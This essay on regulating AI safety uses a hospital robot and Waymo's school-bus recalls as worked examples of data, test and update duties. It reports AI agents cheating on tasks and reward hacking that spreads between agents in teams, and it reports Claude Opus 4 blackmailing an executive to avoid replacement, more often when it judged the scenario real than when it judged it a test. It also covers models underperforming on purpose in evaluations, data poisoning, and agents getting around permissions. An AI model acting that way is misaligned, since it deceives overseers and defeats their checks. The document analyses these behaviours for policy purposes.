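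Smaller gaps are less informative. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon may be partly luck. The average also doesn't show which scenarios a model fails in. A model could score 4 per cent by cheating in 4 per cent of the runs of every scenario, or by always cheating in one scenario and never in the other 24. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which helps a regulator tell these cases apart.

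The score doesn't show how often a model will cheat in real use, because Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios rather than drawing them at random from everything people ask agents to do. Even a random sample of 25 scenarios would be small. Repeating each one may add as little information as repeating mower trials in the same garden, in which case a perfect record would still leave an upper limit of about 11 per cent on the rate of cheating. A mower's tester can pick customers' addresses at random, but there is no list of a general-purpose model's tasks to pick from, and next year's tasks will be different. The score also gives a deleted file the same weight as a harmless shortcut.

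Results from other settings confirm that the rate of cheating depends on the task. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks that summer and caught all five cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94 per cent did so if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. A certificate based on tests of agents working alone would therefore be badly wrong for a company that runs them in teams.

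Failures are also difficult to count. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheats. If a judge misses half of them, a measured rate of 4 per cent means a true rate of 8 per cent. Efroni plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. The resulting count is reliable for those shortcuts but can miss others that an agent finds.

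### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had deliberately programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because test tasks often look artificial, with invented companies and implausibly convenient evidence.

In an example Anthropic published in 2025, researchers placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company, where emails gave it both a motive and the means to blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. They told the model to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was a test. The researchers did not control what the model concluded, so some other difference between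 the runs may explain part of the gap. A model's written reasoning may also give an incomplete account of why it acted.

A model may consider whether it is being tested even when the task is ordinary. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* tested four models on a simple sorting task, sometimes in an impossible version, and found remarks in Claude Opus 4's reasoning about whether it was in an evaluation. The agents often cheated on the impossible version even when the instructions explicitly prohibited cheating.

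Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but fails 5 per cent of the tests it mistakes for real use. The measured failure rate is 0.2 × 5 = 1 per cent, while the rate in real use is 5 per cent. Running ten times as many tests would make the 1 per cent estimate more precise but no closer to 5 per cent. The rule of three and forecasts of rare behaviour also fail here, because they too assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

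The EU Code treats it as deception when a model detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms, and it requires testers to use the best available techniques to reduce that risk. They must also show that their results are a good guide to behaviour outside the test, for example by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. A bank of 2,000 exam-style questions would do poorly by that standard.

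New York's Act treats deception mainly as a reportable incident. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* quotes the definition, which includes a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The definition excludes deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it. This exception is sensible because otherwise every successful search for deception would create a reportable incident, giving developers a reason to search less. But it makes monitoring real use more important, since the first evidence that a model behaves well only in tests will come from real use.

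### Duties on data alone

If tests are this hard to trust, a legislator may choose to regulate the training data instead, as the Commission's sentence of 2020 did. For general-purpose models, the first problem is that training on dangerous material may also make the model more dangerous. A mower becomes safer when its training pictures include children at dusk, but a language model that has learned from detailed instructions for making a nerve agent may get better at answering dangerous requests as well as recognising them. The Chinese standard mostly calls for removing harmful content. It then recommends that the rules for labelling separate safety examples cover all 31 risks, so that the model learns how to respond to them.

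Filters remove only the harmful content they can detect, and even a few per cent left in the data can matter. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found that contaminating 1 to 5 per cent of the data was enough to make models dishonest in unrelated areas. The Chinese checks allow up to 5 per cent harmful content in a source and 4 per cent in the manual sample. The paper's percentages and the Chinese limits measure different things, so the finding doesn't show that those limits are unsafe.

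In October 2026 researchers at Anthropic showed that training data can pass a safety screening and still make a model misaligned, meaning that it behaves in harmful ways its developer did not intend. A screen typically judges examples one at a time, whereas training combines the influence of all of them. The experiment was a deliberate stress test, so it provides little evidence of how often ordinary data has this effect.

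Vaid's experiments show a different limit. The agents began to cheat because of what they saw while working, although their training data had not changed. Even a thorough inspection of that data could not have distinguished an agent with a cheating neighbour from one without. After training, an agent's behaviour still depends on its tools, its instructions and the other agents around it.

A duty on data is still useful against dangers that start in the data, such as examples planted to make a model misbehave when its input contains a secret phrase. But it can't be the main way to show that a general-purpose model is safe. The main evidence has to come from testing the finished model with the tools it will have, and from observing its behaviour in use.

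Developers can also limit what an agent is able to do, even though they can't limit what people will ask of it. An agent without permission to delete other teams' files can't delete them, even in a scenario nobody has imagined. Like the mower's bumper sensor, this safeguard doesn't depend on a complete list of dangerous situations, but someone has to test whether the agent can get around it, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Restricting permissions also doesn't prevent harm from the text a model writes, such as instructions for making a weapon.

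## How the duty could be worded and checked

Suppose a company wants to sell hospitals a robot that carries medicines and meals through the corridors. The robot weighs 80 kilograms and drives at walking speed. A laser scanner 20 centimetres above the floor measures the distance to obstacles, and a learned model uses a camera to tell people from objects. Five situations could be dangerous:

- The laser beam passes through a clean glass door, so the scanner reports an open corridor.
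- A small child lies flat on the floor, below the beam.
- During a fire evacuation, nurses push beds along a corridor where the robot is standing.
- A patient walks with a drip stand. The robot mistakes the gap between them for free space and tears out the line.
- Something happens that nobody has ever thought of.

What the company has to do about each situation depends on how the legislator words the duty.

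### Data, tests or the whole system

A company can comply with a duty on training data by adding 500 pictures of children lying on floors, and still sell a robot that runs over a child lying on the floor. Required tests would expose that failure. A duty that covers how the whole system behaves also lets the company mount a second scanner close to the floor, which may protect the child better than adding pictures.

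One objection to regulating the whole system is that an authority may discover poor data only after the robot is finished, when changes are expensive. But the law can require records of the data as evidence without prescribing what the data must contain. The company also has a reason to check the data early, because failing a test at the end would delay the sale.

### Which dangers count

A rule based on what a competent developer should have anticipated has to specify what the developer must be competent in. Any nurse knows that drip lines get caught, but an engineer designing a hospital robot may not. The legislator could therefore require the company to consult people who work where the robot will operate. Companies may object that after an accident, someone can always name one more person they should have asked. The rule can prevent such claims by listing the people to consult, such as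 a nurse, a porter and the hospital's fire officer.

Suppose each hospital has to evacuate a ward once in 20 years. A likelihood threshold of once in ten years per hospital would exclude evacuations, although a robot blocking a corridor could kill several patients. If 400 hospitals use the robot, they will have about 20 evacuations a year in total. A threshold that counts events across all the robots and falls as severity rises would include them. To stop companies from understating severity, a regulator can publish severity classes with examples. An assessor can then see whether two companies have put the same accident in different classes.

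If the law also requires companies to search for dangers, an assessor can test a company's search by spending two days on a ward and listing the dangers seen there. If the company's list is missing half of the dangers the assessor noticed, its search was poor.

### The domain and the robot's behaviour outside it

The company will state an operational domain, such as level hospital corridors with no fire alarm sounding. It could make its task easier by also excluding glass doors and children, but few hospitals would then match the description. One remedy is to accept an exclusion only if the robot can detect when it has reached that limit. A robot connected to the alarm system can detect the alarm, so the company may exclude fires. The company can't exclude children lying on the floor if the robot can't detect them. This rule would shut out some useful robots that can't detect all their limits,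 but a hospital could still use one in a locked service corridor.

Companies already narrow domains when they discover a fault. Recall notices from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describe two examples from 2026. Waymo's software could let a car drive into standing water on faster roads, so the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a fix. The freeway restriction after the construction-zone incidents was also an interim measure.

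The law also has to require safe behaviour outside the domain. "The robot shall stop" is easy to check, but a robot that stops in a doorway during a fire blocks the beds and may keep a fire door from closing. Requiring the robot to move to where it endangers nobody is better, though vaguer. The company can make this requirement precise by specifying a response for each limit, such as clearing the corridor within 30 seconds of the alarm, and an assessor can then test that response.

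### Five clauses applied to the robot

The following model clauses are illustrations. None is the text of an actual law, although some echo existing wording.

1. **All relevant scenarios**, as in the Commission's sentence of 2020: "Training and test data shall cover all scenarios relevant to preventing harm."
2. **Recognisable and realistic scenarios**, as in the German reply: "Training and test data shall cover dangerous scenarios that are recognisable and realistic."
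3. **Foreseeable risks**, as in Article 9 of the AI Act: "The provider shall look for known and reasonably foreseeable risks, reduce them to an acceptable level and test the result."
4. **Official list**, like the fixed tests for automated vehicles: "The system shall pass every test in the annex."
5. **Risk limit and safe response**: "Within its stated domain, the system shall seriously injure fewer than one person per million hours of operation. It shall detect when it leaves that domain and move to a position where it endangers nobody."

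Suppose that the annex to the official list contains a glass door, a standing child and a fire alarm.

| Situation | All relevant scenarios | Recognisable and realistic | Foreseeable risks | Official list | Risk limit and safe response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass door | Data required | Data required | Reduce and test | Must pass | Injuries count towards the limit |
| Child on the floor | Data required | Data required, unless too rare to be "realistic" | Reduce and test | Not covered | Injuries count towards the limit |
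| Fire evacuation | Data required | Disputed, because it is rare | Reduce and test | Must pass | Robot must clear the way |
| Drip line | Data required | Depends on whether nurses' knowledge counts | Depends on whether nurses' knowledge counts | Not covered | Only serious injuries count |
| Unheard-of event | Breach, on the strict reading | Excused | Excused until someone discovers it | Not covered | Injuries count, even if nobody could foresee them |

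The two clauses on data nominally cover most of the situations, but neither requires the robot to pass a test. Only the official list gives the company certainty before the sale. Its weakness is that whoever wrote the annex thought of a standing child but not one lying down. An authority can add the missing test, but usually only after someone points out the gap.

The risk limit covers even unheard-of events, but a robot can meet it and still have a serious fault. If the robot meets a child lying on the floor only once in five million hours, it could hit every such child and stay within the limit. It could also tear out a drip every week as long as the patients were only bruised. By the rule of three, showing that the robot meets the limit takes three million hours without a serious injury. That is 300 days for 500 robots running 20 hours a day, so a company can't collect the evidence before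 it sells any robots.

The clause on foreseeable risks handles the first three situations best, because it requires the company to make the robot safer and accounts for severity as well as probability. But it leaves "acceptable" to the company's judgement. A legislator can combine it with a short official list of well-known dangers and with the duty to respond safely outside the domain. The three duties overlap, since one staged test with a glass door can serve as evidence for both the list and the risk assessment. This reduces the extra cost that companies will object to.

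### The list and the record of exclusions

The company knows its robot best, the hospital knows its corridors, and the authority hears about accidents with other companies' robots. It therefore makes sense for the authority to set a minimum list of dangerous situations and for the company to extend it with the hospital's help. Companies may, however, cover only the situations on the authority's list.

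A written record of excluded scenarios makes that harder. For every danger the company considered but left out of its tests, the record gives the reason, the evidence, the person who decided and a review date. An invented entry might read: "Robot drives between patient and drip stand. Left out because patients keep the stand close. Evidence: none. Review after six months." An assessor can see from this entry that nobody observed patients to check the reason. In 2020 a German expert proposed a similar explanation for scenarios that a lane keeping system would not need to handle.

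Companies may write as little as possible in such a record for fear that it would help an injured patient's lawyer. The law can counter this by treating an exclusion as evidence of care if the company gives its reasons, and treating failure to list an obvious danger as evidence of neglect. The company could keep the record short by grouping scenarios that it excludes for the same reason, such as all those that require the robot to climb stairs.

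### Hidden tests and outside assessors

An assessor who keeps the exact test conditions secret can find out whether the robot copes with children on floors in general or only with the dummy in the company's own tests. If the robot fails in 10 per cent of possible positions, testing ten randomly chosen positions would have a 65 per cent chance of revealing a failure, and testing 30 would have about a 96 per cent chance. The robot has to manage the whole published range of conditions in use anyway, which answers the objection companies may raise that it is unfair to fail a test they could not see.

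If the company chooses and pays the assessor, a strict assessor may lose customers. The authority could instead assign assessors from an approved pool and charge every company the same fee for the same work. Assigning assessors may cause delays where few people understand both robots and hospitals, so the authority could require outside assessment only for systems that can seriously injure someone.

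### The burden of proof

Before the sale, the company should have to prove that it has met the duty, because it has the robot, the data and the test results. After an accident, the question is whether the company should have found the danger. If the authority has to prove everything, a company benefits from having kept no records. But if the burden is on the company, it has to prove that no competent developer would have thought of the scenario, which is almost impossible.

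The law can divide the burden of proof between the company and the authority. The company first has to show that it searched properly, by producing its list, its record of exclusions and its test results. If it can't, the authority may presume that a proper search would have found the danger. Otherwise, the authority has to prove that the search should have found it. This is still hard on an honest company with untidy files, so the company should be able to rebut the presumption, particularly when it faces a fine.

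### The cost to small firms

If the search, the staged tests and the assessor cost €200,000 in total, a company that sells 2,000 robots pays €100 per robot, and one that sells 20 pays €10,000 per robot. The Future of Life Institute notes that the EU's 2026 amendment of the AI Act simplifies documentation for small and somewhat larger firms. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly provided more time.

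But a small company's robot is just as heavy, and the child needs the same protection from it. Relief should therefore make it cheaper to show that the robot is safe, while keeping the standard the same. An authority could offer free templates, ready-made simulations of the scenarios on its list and a test corridor that small firms can book. Large firms might complain that this subsidizes their competitors, but it would also save inspectors time because the results would arrive in a uniform format.

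### Waymo and the school buses

A duty to update has to specify what a provider must do once someone reports a danger. Waymo's encounters with American school buses show why a software correction alone may not be enough. When a school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and drivers have to stop and wait because children may cross the road.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025. The cars already had a function to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles, and the release changed how they predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out.

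Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. The same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus, close to children getting off. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), a media report about the Atlanta incident led the regulator to open an investigation on 17 October. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the regulator thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

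Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November and announced a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. But the school district in Austin, Texas, which had cameras on all 519 of its buses, counted 19 violations, about 1.5 a week, according to its letter in NHTSA's files. Five of them came after Waymo had written on 5 November that updates were in place. Waymo didn't finish installing the correction until 17 November, so these five alone don't prove it failed.

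The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school-bus hours. The company declined, believing its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test. Two or three more violations followed, and the total was 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

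One of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an event of 12 January. The car stopped correctly and sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Human drivers in five other vehicles also passed the bus. A test of the software fault from August would not have revealed this danger. After a report, a provider should therefore test the whole scenario of a school bus stopping for children, including the role of remote staff, and not only the cause its engineers found.

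Investigators added another incident, from 25 March, to their inquiry (Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*). In November 2026 the regulator began examining whether the recall was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) puts the number of vehicles concerned at 2,895. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that opening such a query does not mean the regulator has found the fix inadequate.

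### What an update duty should require

A scenario becomes known once somebody reports it. Waymo could no longer call the school-bus scenario unforeseeable after 22 September 2025, and its competitors could hardly do so after the regulator published its investigation in October. An update duty could give the provider a fixed number of days to restrict the system or add a safeguard, and a longer period to fix the fault and prove that the fix works.

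Judging by the district's figures, that proof would take weeks. At 1.5 violations a week, two weeks would bring three on average, and the chance of none would be about 5 per cent. Two weeks without a violation would therefore be good evidence that the rate had fallen. To show that it had fallen by at least 90 per cent, to 0.15 a week or less, Waymo would need 20 weeks without one, because at 0.15 a week it would take that long to reach an average of three. This assumes that the cars meet buses as often as before and that the cameras keep recording. A four-hour test in a car park can't provide such evidence, although it can reveal that a correction has failed.

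In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks when a company should stop operating instead of trying one correction after another. He suggests a points system like the one for human drivers, in which repeated violations would force a company to suspend service or exclude the situation from its operational domain. He roughly estimates that Waymo's cars violated school-bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers.

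The main objection to a suspension is that driverless cars have fewer crashes overall, so replacing them with human drivers may cause some injuries. The district's proposed hours, 5:20 to 9:30 and 15:00 to 19:00, also cover much of the working day. But Koopman mentions narrower measures, such as using safety drivers or avoiding the buses' routes, since tracking apps can show where the buses are. A legislator could require the narrowest restriction that removes the danger and keep it in place until the provider proves that its fix works.

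The August release also shows that an update can introduce a new danger, so providers should rerun the tests for known scenarios before every release. Repeating every staged test would be too expensive for weekly updates, but providers can run simulations automatically and reserve staged tests for changes that affect how the system reacts to people.

### Reporting serious incidents

An authority can treat a scenario as known only if someone reports it. Article 73 of the AI Act therefore requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authority. They must report as soon as they establish that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* lists shorter limits of ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or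 a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system during the investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule preserves evidence but could delay an urgent correction, so the provider should report at once and keep a copy of the faulty version. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

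Article 73 will probably have little practical effect until the postponed rules for high-risk systems start to apply, and it may never apply to the hospital robot. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from a French workplace safety body, explains that the 2026 amendment moved machinery to the part of the Act's annex where the Act's technical obligations do not apply. To require reports about such robots, legislators would have to put the duty in the machinery rules.

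Another gap is that Article 73 covers only incidents that have already done damage, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights. Nobody was hurt when Waymo's cars passed the school buses, so a similar rule for cars would probably not have required any reports. Yet the first aim in the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) is to detect risks early. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents involving AI agents may not be.

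A legislator could close part of the gap by requiring reports of a few precisely defined near misses, such as any contact between a robot and a person. Authorities may fear getting too many trivial reports, so they could accept near misses as a monthly table, with one line per event, and reserve the 15-day procedure for injuries.

### Shared scenario databases

Under Article 73, national authorities pass reports to the Commission, but nobody has to tell other providers. If one company's robot tears out a drip line, a competitor may learn of the danger only when its own robot does the same. Koopman sees a similar problem with the school buses. He thinks a major benefit of the federal investigation is that the whole industry can learn lessons that Waymo would otherwise keep secret.

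A shared database could briefly describe each reported scenario, the range of conditions and the harm that followed. After a set period, perhaps 90 days, every provider of a similar system would have to treat the scenario as known and either test it or enter it in the record of exclusions with a reason.

Companies will object that they would be revealing trade secrets and giving competitors the results of expensive searches. But the database doesn't need the robot's code or design, and if reporting is compulsory, every contributor also receives the others' scenarios. The authority could offer lower fees to companies that submit dangers they found through their own research, before any incident.

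The wording of each entry determines how much others learn from it. "Robot catches a drip line" helps only companies that sell to hospitals. "Robot drives between a person and something attached to that person" also covers an oxygen tube, a dog on a lead and a toddler on reins. Each entry should therefore describe the danger broadly enough for other providers to recognise it, and include the details of the original accident so that they can stage a test.
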